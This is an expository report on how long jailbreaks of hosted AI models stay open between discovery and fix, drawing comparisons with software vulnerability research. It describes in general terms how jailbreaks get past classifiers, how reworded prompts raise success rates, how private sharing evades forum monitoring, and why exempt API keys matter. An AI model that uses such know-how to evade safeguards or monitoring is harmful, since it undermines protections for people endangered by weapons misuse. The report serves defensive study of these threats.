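# The time between discovery of a new jailbreak and a deployed fix

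## What the exposure window is and which dates define it

The exposure window is the time from the first discovery of a jailbreak by anyone to a working fix on every affected model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces output they should block. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse help with things like building bombs or breaking into computer networks. Making any model fully immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Developers therefore expect new jailbreaks to keep appearing, and it matters how quickly they fix each one.

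### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unblocks a single behaviour. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak from ChatGPT's early days was universal and worked on questions about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content.

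Whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends partly on how people test. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers had testers attack a protected model for more than 1,700 hours. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to draw answers to all eight forbidden questions, each about as detailed as an unprotected model would give. No tester found one, but a method that drew seven such answers would not have counted, so a developer can report zero universal jailbreaks even if a method works on most of the questions.

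Developers layer several safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Monitoring searches past traffic for signs of misuse, and account controls limit who can use which model. Anthropic uses all four on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Each layer misses some attacks. Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

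Classifiers also produce false positives, where they block harmless requests. Anthropic accepts some of these deliberately. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A jailbreak may unlock only requests within that margin and give an attacker nothing useful. The safeguards have still failed, but it's hard to say that anyone was exposed to much risk.

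### Words borrowed from software security

Most of the vocabulary for this window comes from people who fix ordinary software, who have argued about similar windows for decades. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change that repairs one. Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability depends on whether a rule about what a model may say counts as a security policy, and companies disagree about that. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, uses the broader word "flaw", which also covers violations of safety policies.

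Sources define "zero-day" differently, and CERT/CC avoids the term. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* applies it to any vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a patch. The name refers to the number of days the vendor (the company that makes the software) has known of the problem. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a vulnerability before its public disclosure. If someone published a flaw yesterday and nobody has released a patch, the flaw is a zero-day under RAND's definition, but an attack on it today is not a zero-day attack under Bilge and Dumitras's.

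Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. The wait before publication, called an embargo, often lasts 90 days for software, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), and when it ends the flaw usually gets a numbered entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

The exposure window also comes from computer security, where Schneier (2000) described a "window of exposure" with five phases in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. At first the flaw exists but nobody has noticed it. Then a few people know, then everyone knows, then someone releases a tool that automates the attack, and finally the vendor issues a patch and users gradually install it. The window closes when they have installed it. Schneier cared less about its length than about what he called the area under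 the curve, since a flaw that three people know about for a month may do less damage than one that a million people know about for a day. He counted the phase before discovery as part of the window, but for jailbreaks it makes more sense to start at discovery, because nobody can use the method until then.

### Six dates and four intervals

Six dates mark out the life of a jailbreak:

1. First found. Someone, anywhere, gets the method to work.
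2. First used or published. Someone obtains harmful output with it, or posts it where others can copy it.
3. Known to the developer. A report, a public post or the company's own monitoring brings it to the attention of staff.
4. Confirmed. Staff reproduce the method and judge how serious it is.
5. First mitigation live. An interim mitigation, a quick and partial measure, begins to limit the harm.
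6. Fix live on every affected model, and tested.

The exposure window has four stages. Noticing runs from the first discovery of the jailbreak to the day the developer learns of it. Rating runs from that day to confirmation. Building runs from confirmation until the lasting fix is ready, and any interim mitigation usually arrives during this stage. Rolling out runs from then until the fix is live and tested everywhere.

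Real cases do not always follow the list. People may use a jailbreak before or after it is published, and either event may never happen. The developer may learn of the jailbreak from a public post. Sometimes a company skips the interim measure, or applies one before it has finished rating the problem.

"Published" also needs a careful definition. Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues (2009), in *Modelling the Security Ecosystem*, timed events in the life cycles of more than 27,000 software vulnerabilities, measuring from the date of disclosure. They accepted a disclosure only if the information was free, came from an independent and widely accepted source, and carried a risk rating from experts, which ruled out forum posts. That rule is sensible for building a clean dataset, but a jailbreak posted on social media without an expert rating is just as easy to copy. For jailbreaks, publication has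 to mean the first moment that strangers could get the method.

An invented case shows how much the choice of dates matters. On 2 March a hobbyist finds a universal jailbreak and shares it with a few friends. One of them uses it on 9 March to get instructions the model should have withheld. On 20 March another friend posts it on a public forum. A reader reports it to the developer on 23 March, and staff reproduce it the next day and rate it serious. On 25 March they tighten a classifier on all their models, which blocks most attempts but also annoys many innocent users. A retrained classifier is ready on 31 March. It goes live on the company's main model on 3 April and on the last older model on 8 April. Testers finish checking the new classifier that same day.

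Noticing took 21 days, rating 1, building 7 and rolling out 8, for a total of 37. But here is every answer the developer, a journalist or a regulator could give to the question of how long it took:

| Clock starts at | To first mitigation (25 March) | To fix on main model (3 April) | To fix everywhere, tested (8 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First found, 2 March | 23 days | 32 days | 37 days |
| First harmful use, 9 March | 16 days | 25 days | 30 days |
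| Published, 20 March | 5 days | 14 days | 19 days |
| Reported to developer, 23 March | 2 days | 11 days | 16 days |
| Confirmed, 24 March | 1 day | 10 days | 15 days |

A company that says it responded within a day of confirming the problem and a critic who complains of 37 days of exposure are both telling the truth. The fair starting point for judging the developer's work is 23 March, because it couldn't fix a jailbreak it hadn't heard of, though one could ask why its monitoring missed the jailbreak for two weeks after the first harmful use. The public's exposure should be counted from 2 March. By Schneier's measure of area, the worst period may well be the five days from 20 to 25 March, when anyone could copy the method and nothing blocked it.

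### Why the starting date is usually missing

The invented case has a known date of first discovery, which real cases lack. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, traced three software flaws through CERT/CC's incident files and observed that often nobody can date a discovery, because the finder may never disclose it. Bilge and Dumitras write that, in general, no one can establish exactly when the vendor or the criminals found a flaw, or even which of them found it first.

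Bilge and Dumitras found a way to trace attacks back to earlier start dates. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known vulnerabilities, then searched download records from 11 million computers for the earliest appearance of each file. Eighteen vulnerabilities had been exploited before anyone disclosed them, and for 11 of these there had been no previous sign of it. The download records only began in February 2008, so the earliest attacks in the study may have begun earlier than the records show, and they asked readers to treat their durations as lower bounds.

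A developer that keeps records of conversations could try the same thing with a jailbreak, searching old traffic for the method once someone reports it. The search might uncover earlier use, but it would miss anyone who had found the method and not used it, or who had used it only on another company's model.

Independent discovery makes the true start of the window harder to identify. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to attack it, CNAS reports. If one skilled team can find a jailbreak that quickly, another may have found it earlier. In the invented case, suppose a criminal group had found the same trick in January and kept it secret. The true window would be months long, but the figures in the table would not change. Most measured windows are therefore lower bounds,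 because they start at a report or a publication, the only dates available.

Some jailbreaks never enter any record. CERT/CC's files on break-ins in the 1990s were incomplete for a similar reason. Only some victims reported them, and Arbaugh and colleagues noted that most organisations preferred to keep quiet. Even established catalogues of software vulnerabilities still have gaps. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found that of 2,099 vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products published between October 2025 and September 2026, 122 appear only in China's national database and have no CVE number. Reporting for AI is much less settled. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and many jailbreaks end up on social media.

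Jailbreaks with missing dates are unlikely to resemble those with complete records. A jailbreak gets a full set of dates when its finder and the model's developer are both willing to share what they know. One that a small group uses secretly for a year has no report and no fix, so it is left out of any average. These omissions probably make exposure windows look shorter than they are, but nobody can say by how much.

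### Hosted models and installed software

Software timings are the best comparison available, but they differ from jailbreak timings in two ways. The first is who has to act. CERT/CC separates the product, such as Windows 10, from the instance, a particular machine running it. When a vendor patches a product that runs on other people's computers, each instance stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch. Some owners test patches for weeks first, some never hear of them, and some decide to live with the risk, so the delay "can become indefinite", according to CERT/CC's *Deployment*. Frei and colleagues therefore treat installation as a spread of dates across a population of users, with no single day marking the end.

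A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can change the model's safeguards once for everyone, and users don't have to do anything. In principle, this reduces the last part of the window to almost nothing, whereas for installed software that part can be the longest. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lack this advantage.

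In practice, "once" is a slight simplification. Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name, so a report may not tell the developer which of these the jailbreak affects. Safeguards also differ between customers. Anthropic gives some manually vetted users access to models without the classifiers that restrict other users' output.

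The exposure window is harder to measure for hosted services. A vendor that needs millions of people to install a patch has to announce it, which creates a public record of the date. An operator can repair a cloud service faster and without users' help, but CERT/CC notes that such repairs often lead to no public disclosure.

### What "fixed" means for a jailbreak

The other difference is in the fix. Many software vulnerabilities are caused by a specific mistake, such as a program failing to check the length of a username, and the attack stops working once an engineer corrects the code. A jailbreak usually has no such coding mistake to correct. A model learns from examples when to refuse and when to answer, and the border it learns between the two is approximate. CNAS explains that better training data can sharpen this border but cannot make it perfect. A jailbreak is a region of possible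 inputs on the wrong side of the border, and the reported prompt is one point in that region.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, raises the question of how a data scientist can "patch" a model, for instance by retraining it. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. The same paper says that when a software flaw has no known fix, the industry usually blocks known exploits and makes further attacks harder.

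So "fixed" means the method now succeeds rarely enough. The classifier Anthropic built after an outside report on Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, Anthropic says, and also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A block rate is hard to interpret without some idea of how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and account controls may cut someone off long before the hundredth.

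The closing date of the window is less definite than it looks on a timeline, because someone has to choose the success rate that counts as fixed and the prompts for the test. Those prompts ought to include variants, which are changed versions of the jailbreak that may get past a fix made for the original. If a variant works the day after the fix goes live, one could say that the old window never closed or that a new one has opened. A developer that takes the second view can report three windows of four days each, even though an attacker had twelve days of uninterrupted access.

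## How long software vulnerabilities stay open

The time a software vulnerability stays open is easier to measure than the time a jailbreak does, because a patch has a release date and an attack on properly patched code normally fails every time. Researchers have measured most stages of this window, but each study covers only one stage and uses its own set of flaws, so adding up the averages would not give the length of a typical window. The stages are also worth considering separately because some delays in ordinary software can't happen on a hosted model, and others are probably longer there.

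### Most break-ins came after the patch

In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh studied the three flaws behind the most incidents in CERT/CC's files for 1996 to 1999. They counted an incident only if there was clear evidence that someone had broken in through that flaw. The results surprised them, because they had expected attacks to climb after a flaw's discovery and fall once a patch was out.

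One of the three flaws was in phf, a program that let people search a staff directory through a web server. Jennifer Myers posted the flaw to a public mailing list on 5 February 1996, and over the next few weeks several organisations published instructions for fixing it. In June someone released a script that automated the attack. Break-ins rose sharply only in August, six months after the disclosure, and continued until November 1998. Administrators took better care of machines running BIND, software that looks up internet addresses, and attackers exploited a flaw in it for only about six months.

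In all three cases a patch had been available for at least a month before victims reported break-ins to CERT/CC. Arbaugh and his colleagues concluded that automation, more than disclosure, set off the mass attacks, and that administrators could have prevented almost all the reported break-ins by installing patches. In *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (2000), Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues fitted the same formula to all three cases. Under this formula, the total number of reports grows with the square root of time, so new reports come fastest at the start and then slow down but never stop completely.

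The sample is only three flaws, all chosen because many people had attacked them, so it excludes any flaw that everyone patched promptly. It also counts only break-ins that victims noticed and reported, so clumsy attacks are overrepresented. *Windows of Vulnerability* concedes that better patching would have stopped mainly attackers who run other people's scripts, and that skilled attackers would probably have got in anyway.

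On a hosted model, most of this delay disappears because the developer installs the fix itself. But misuse may peak before there is a fix to install. It took four months for someone to automate the attack on phf, and web administrators in 1996 did not use that time to protect their servers. A jailbreak that works by pasting in a block of text needs no automating, so misuse could peak within hours of publication.

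### Before the vendor knows

*Before We Knew It*, by Bilge and Dumitras, reports that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. The average is based on 18 flaws they traced through download records, and individual attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure*. After a flaw became public, the number of attacks on it increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

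The few attacks that happen before a flaw is disclosed can still do harm. RAND points out that attackers use secret flaws against organisations that keep up with their patches, because old flaws still work against everyone else. These early attacks may therefore hit the best-defended targets.

RAND also had data from the attackers' side. A private group, which the report calls BUSBY, gave it records of 207 exploits built between 2002 and 2016, including the dates when BUSBY's researchers found the underlying flaws. For 127 of them, RAND could study how long the flaw lasted before an outsider found and disclosed it. About half were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so RAND used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. This method counts each secret flaw as having lasted at least until the data ended.

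The median flaw remained undisclosed for 5.07 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter were expected to last more than nine and a half. The mean was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8, but it depends on extrapolation because the longest-lived flaws were still undisclosed when the data ended. RAND tested whether features such as a flaw's type or the platform it affected predicted a short life, and found no statistically significant predictors.

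The figures of 312 days and 6.9 years conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and different sets of flaws. Bilge and Dumitras counted their 312 days from the first recorded attack, so they could only include flaws that attackers had used and that somebody later caught. The 6.9 years for BUSBY's flaws starts at discovery, and many of those flaws never became public.

A jailbreak of a hosted model probably can't stay useful for 6.9 years, if only because developers replace their models much faster than that. ChatGPT is only four years old. Twenty-one of BUSBY's 207 exploits stopped working on current versions because the vendor had rewritten the code for unrelated reasons, without noticing the flaw. Replacing a model could disable a secret jailbreak in the same accidental way, but if the new model has the same weakness, the finder could use the jailbreak on it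 too.

A jailbreak of a hosted model is also harder to keep secret than a software exploit, because every use passes through the developer's own systems, where the developer has a chance to notice it. A software vendor usually sees nothing when an attacker breaks into a user's machine. None of the exploit builders RAND spoke to believed that a customer's use of an exploit had ever given it away, though they admitted that they rarely knew what customers did with their exploits.

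### How often someone else finds the same flaw

A flaw that one person keeps secret may still reach the vendor, or a criminal, if someone else finds it. RAND estimated how often outsiders found and disclosed the flaws in BUSBY's stock, removing dead exploits at the end of each period as a real owner would. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the stock in a median 90-day period and 5.76% in a median year. Over the full 14 years, with no exploits removed, the share was about 40%.

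These rates are hard to reconcile with a mean life of 6.9 years. If the stock of flaws shrank at a steady rate, that mean life would imply losing around 13% of it each year, more than double RAND's figure. The mismatch is probably due in part to the two calculations using different stocks. The survival estimate excluded flaws that vendors had removed by accident, while the yearly rate included them. The yearly rate is also a median over years that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, so "about 6% a year" is not a constant rate.

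In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got higher numbers with a different measure, how often two different parties reported the same flaw. Across more than 2,600 recorded vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library), the overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, before a manual check removed duplicates that Google's testing software had generated and repeat reports from the same person.

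For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other. A new tool or idea may lead several people to the same flaw at once. The cluster of early rediscoveries may also be partly an artefact, since people stop reporting a flaw once it is fixed.

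RAND suggests that its own rates are low because private exploit builders look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different techniques. The people in Herr's data mostly looked at the same products in similar ways. Jailbreak hunters seem closer to Herr's group, because they attack a handful of well-known models through the same text box, whatever they intend to do with the result.

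Both studies also predate AI tools that find vulnerabilities, and people who maintain software now report far more duplicate discoveries. Jacob Bachmeyer argued on an open-source security mailing list in April 2026 that flaws found with a language model should count as already public, because anyone who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, supported this from experience, saying that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaw to Red Hat while it was still under embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were now reported more than once.

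The Linux kernel's security list has the same problem. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says it went from two or three reports a week about two years ago to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the reports were correct, and every day two people would find the same bug, which he says had never happened before. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has warned contributors that somebody else has probably found any bug they find with AI. These are impressions, and "maybe a third" isn't directly comparable to Herr's 12.7% because the methods differ, but four people on three projects describe the same change.

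Independent discovery of the same flaw by different people is the software finding that applies most directly to jailbreaks, and the problem may be worse there. Looking for a jailbreak takes an account and some patience, and doesn't require reading any code. If language models lead different people to the same bugs, they may well lead different people to the same jailbreaks. These repeat discoveries are also harder to count, because two prompts can exploit the same weakness without sharing any words. A developer that matches reports by their text would record them as unrelated discoveries.

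The rediscovery rate affects how risky an embargo is. If outsiders find fewer than 1% of secret flaws within 90 days, keeping quiet for that long adds very little risk. If a third of flaws are found twice before they are fixed, some of the second finders won't report them, and each week of delay adds substantial risk.

### The vendor's time to fix

The best public figures on how quickly vendors fix flaws come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and gives vendors 90 days to fix each one before publishing it. Schoen (2022) reviewed 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 93% of them. The average time from report to fix was 67 days for flaws reported in 2019, 54 for 2020 and 52 for 2021.

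The Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix a vulnerability, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly patch day accounts for some of its delay, because a fix that just misses one release waits for the next. The yearly improvement is uncertain because Project Zero's researchers choose their own targets. Smaller vendors' average more than halved, but the researchers may have moved on to companies that were already quicker.

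For most products, outsiders can't see how the vendor spends those weeks. Open-source browsers are an exception, because anyone can compare the day a patch enters the public code with the day users receive it.

| Browser or engine | Flaws | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
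| WebKit (Apple) | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |
| All three | 75 | 8.8 | 37.3 | 46.1 |

On average, engineers produced a patch in less than nine days, but it took another 37 days, about four fifths of the total, to reach users. This delay is itself dangerous because an attacker can read the public patch and work out what it repairs. Firefox's developers hold back security patches for this reason, which makes their figure in the first column higher than it would otherwise be.

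In principle, a hosted model has no equivalent of the 37 days, because its developer doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled browser release or publish the fix in readable form. Only the 8.8 days is worth comparing, and only loosely, since correcting a few lines of code and retraining a classifier are different jobs. A browser engineer can usually tell whether a patch works by running the attack again. Someone fixing a jailbreak also has to check variants and measure how many harmless requests the new safeguard blocks.

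### Whether the threat of publication speeds vendors up

Schoen thinks Project Zero's threat to publish vulnerabilities after a deadline works. He cautions that vendors may treat the team's reports as a special case, partly because they trust the reports and partly because they know the team will publish. If so, an unknown researcher could expect to wait longer than 52 days for a fix.

Some evidence suggests that vendors time their fixes to the deadline. Project Zero allows an extra 14 days if a vendor promises a fix within them, and 34 of 346 fixes arrived in that period, 22 of them from Microsoft and Apple. Only 18 arrived later. But every vendor in the data faced the same deadline, so there is no comparison group without one. The spread in the table also suggests that release schedules matter a lot, and a company can have a slow schedule with or without the threat of disclosure.

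*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* noted that people often defend disclosure by arguing that embarrassment pushes vendors to make software more secure, but it found no good data for this effect and some anecdotes against it. That finding is about the quality of software, though, and a vendor could easily rush out one patch to avoid a bad headline without improving anything else.

The threat to publish also has to be credible. In May 2026 Anthropic opened a public ledger for vulnerabilities that Claude had found in other people's software under Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to secure important code. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the ledger stayed at its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's own disclosure policy. If finders don't enforce their deadlines, vendors will learn to ignore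 them. A high volume of reports makes this more likely, since a volunteer maintainer who gets ten valid reports a day can't fix them all on time, even under threat of publication.

Disclosure deadlines should work at least as well for hosted models, because the developer can deploy a fix without waiting for a monthly patch day or for users to install it. But publishing a jailbreak when the deadline passes is harder to do responsibly. Administrators who learn of an unpatched software flaw can at least respond, for example by switching off a feature. A jailbreak mostly endangers people who don't use the model, and they have nothing to install or switch off.

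### Waiting for users to install the patch

The phf case shows how long users can take to install a patch. More recent, indirect evidence comes from the age of the flaws that attackers exploit. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. For 148 of them, or 30%, the first evidence of exploitation came more than a year after the flaw's CVE entry, and for 55 it came more than four years after, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Attackers would have little reason to exploit a four-year-old flaw unless many machines still had it.

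The backlog seems to be growing. Tenable (2026), a security firm that contributed data to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, describes a widening gap between the disclosure of vulnerabilities and their repair. Organisations also face many more of the flaws that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists as urgent. Some machines will never get a patch. RAND classed 13 of BUSBY's 207 exploits as "immortal" because the vendors had stopped maintaining the products.

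How long a vulnerability stays open depends heavily on how people run the software. Bagnall describes colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of OpenStack, a large cloud system, while their own workstations update small programs automatically. A hosted model resembles the workstation, and customers who stay on an older version are the closest equivalent to an unpatched machine. An open-weight model is more like an abandoned product.

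When a developer changes a hosted classifier, attackers also get no patch to study. Bagnall writes that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, and that this makes it more important for everyone to patch at the same time. Attackers can still probe the new classifier with altered prompts, which is slower but may show them what the fix misses.

### How fast attackers move

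Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, publishes an average "time to exploit", which measures how long after a patch's release attackers begin using the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before a patch was available.

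A few long-running secret attacks, like those Bilge and Dumitras found, can make the average negative even when most flaws were patched before attackers exploited them. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The average is −7 days, yet a defender who patched promptly would have been safe from attacks on nine of the ten flaws.

VulnCheck's figures make the typical case look slower. VulnCheck counts from the publication of a flaw's CVE entry and reports the median, which Garrity puts at 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026. In that half-year, attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025 and close to the 23.6% that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives for 2024. The sample also differs, in that a third of VulnCheck's new entries were in systems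 for managing websites, many of them small WordPress plugins.

Whether attackers are speeding up depends on the measure. The average and median times to exploitation have both fallen. The share of flaws exploited by publication day rose and then fell, and the number exploited within a month of publication, about 200 in the first half of 2026, has hardly changed. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Perhaps the safest reading is that a defender who needs a month to patch was already at risk in 2024 and is at somewhat greater risk now. CISA has drawn a similar conclusion and asks for the most dangerous flaws to be patched within three days.

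All these figures describe exploited flaws, which are a small minority. For every 100 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 to its exploited list. The rate was similar for flaws that AI tools had found, with 14 of 1,061 exploited when Garrity counted. That count will probably rise, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years after publication.

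Many flaws go unused partly because turning one into a working attack takes effort. BUSBY's expert developers needed a median of 22 days to build an exploit after finding the flaw, and one exploit took 955 days. A jailbreak doesn't need this work because, by definition, the person who finds it has already got the forbidden output. The first use can therefore fall on the day of discovery, and the time to exploit is negative whenever the finder means harm. Without the extra work to deter them, attackers probably use a larger share of jailbreaks than the 1.4% that VulnCheck's ratio gives for software flaws.

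## Noticing a new jailbreak in live traffic

A developer can search its own traffic for jailbreaks that nobody has reported. But a successful jailbreak has already got past the safeguards running at the time. To notice it, the developer needs either a better detector to check the conversation afterwards or information from another source.

### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes using two kinds of classifiers to monitor models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic gives to models that might significantly help someone with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The real-time classifiers have to be fast and use little compute, because the user is waiting. More powerful classifiers scan conversations later, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring.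 They can catch what the real-time classifiers missed, but only after the user has the answer.

Reading traffic later with slower classifiers also lets Anthropic estimate how often jailbreaks succeed and how often the fast classifiers block harmless requests, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic also planned to run the slower classifiers on the accounts of outsiders it pays to attack its models. Because it knows these people are attempting jailbreaks, it can count how many of their successes the monitoring catches.

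Anthropic also pays outside companies for threat intelligence. They search public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks that help with these weapons, any trade in jailbreaks, and leaked API keys, which are passwords that software uses to reach a model. Some vetted customers are exempt from the classifiers, so a thief with one of their keys wouldn't need a jailbreak.

In May 2025, Anthropic expected that, with these measures and quick repairs, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. The forecast covered only public jailbreaks.

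### Jailbreaks that people share openly

Public jailbreaks are the easiest to notice because developers can read the forums where people post them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and websites that collect prompts. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one prompt. Twenty-eight accounts kept posting and refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

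Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts by wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families lasted 42 days and came from two accounts on average. The larger ones averaged 208 days and 24 accounts. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt the prompts that work, while the rest soon vanish. That is plausible, but the durations run from a family's first post to its last, so a family with more posts will tend to look longer-lived anyway.

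The researchers also tried 55 prompts from the 11 largest families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The "Do Anything Now" family first appeared on 8 January. If it followed the average, its prompts still worked on a version dated five months later and mostly failed on one dated ten months later.

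Slow noticing can't explain those months, because the prompts were on public websites and the Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT had 13,500 members. OpenAI probably either lacked a quick fix or didn't consider the problem urgent. The eventual fix seems to have detected the prompts themselves, since the November version refused even to add one and one when the sum was inside an old jailbreak. Small changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

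The study's most quoted figure is that one highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days. It succeeded over 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the researchers measured this on versions from March 2023. The prompt may have stopped working on newer versions while it was still online.

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is newer but tells us less about how long jailbreaks survive. It collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord, rewrote each one in 71 ways, and tried the results on nine commercial models. Only 2% of attempts produced harmful content, from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Many of the rewrites may have spoiled a prompt that worked in its original form, so the 2% isn't comparable with Shen's success rates. The system was designed to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180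 days, but the paper reports only a single snapshot.

There is also far more to read now. By 2025 the same Reddit forum had about 141,000 users, according to *Dark LLMs* (2025). *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found that talk on cybercrime forums about chatbots supposedly built for crime had declined since early 2024, and that discussion of jailbreaking mainstream models had largely replaced it.

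Watching forums for new jailbreaks works only if the watcher has access to the right ones. In Shen's data, jailbreaks reached prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because its users, to avoid detection, asked each other not to post it publicly. Without access to that Discord server, a threat intelligence company would have missed it for over three months, and OpenAI could have seen it sooner only in its own traffic.

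### How quickly a detector goes out of date

A classifier trained on past jailbreaks gets worse at finding them in traffic as people invent new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) measured how quickly this happens. Privacy rules prevented the use of a company's real traffic, so the paper built a substitute dataset covering February to December 2023, with 19,650 harmless requests from real chatbot users and about 3,900 jailbreaks.

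About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen's collection, after Piet's team had checked and relabelled them. The other 3,000 were simulated. The team took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked, and drew ten for each day. Half of the draws imitated novices, who tend to pick whatever is already popular, and the rest imitated experienced users, who pick whatever is gaining votes fastest. The team then paired each prompt with a different harmful question.

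A detector was trained on the first month of data, using labels that people had checked, and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on labels it produced itself, because paying people to label all the new traffic would cost too much. Each week the detector sorted the new requests into jailbreaks and harmless ones, and the team added these to the training data as if every label were correct. When set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The self-trained one missed 0.3%, the same as a detector retrained every week on correct labels.

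A detector can improve by retraining on its own guesses when jailbreaks change slowly, because last week's detector still recognises nearly all of this week's jailbreaks. Each retraining teaches it the small changes, which prepares it for the next week. If the detector starts out too weak, its mistakes enter the training data. A detector that started with one week of labelled data, rather than a month, and retrained on its own guesses missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, while one that never retrained missed 2.0%. Retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about, to save money, also left it slightly worse than no retraining.

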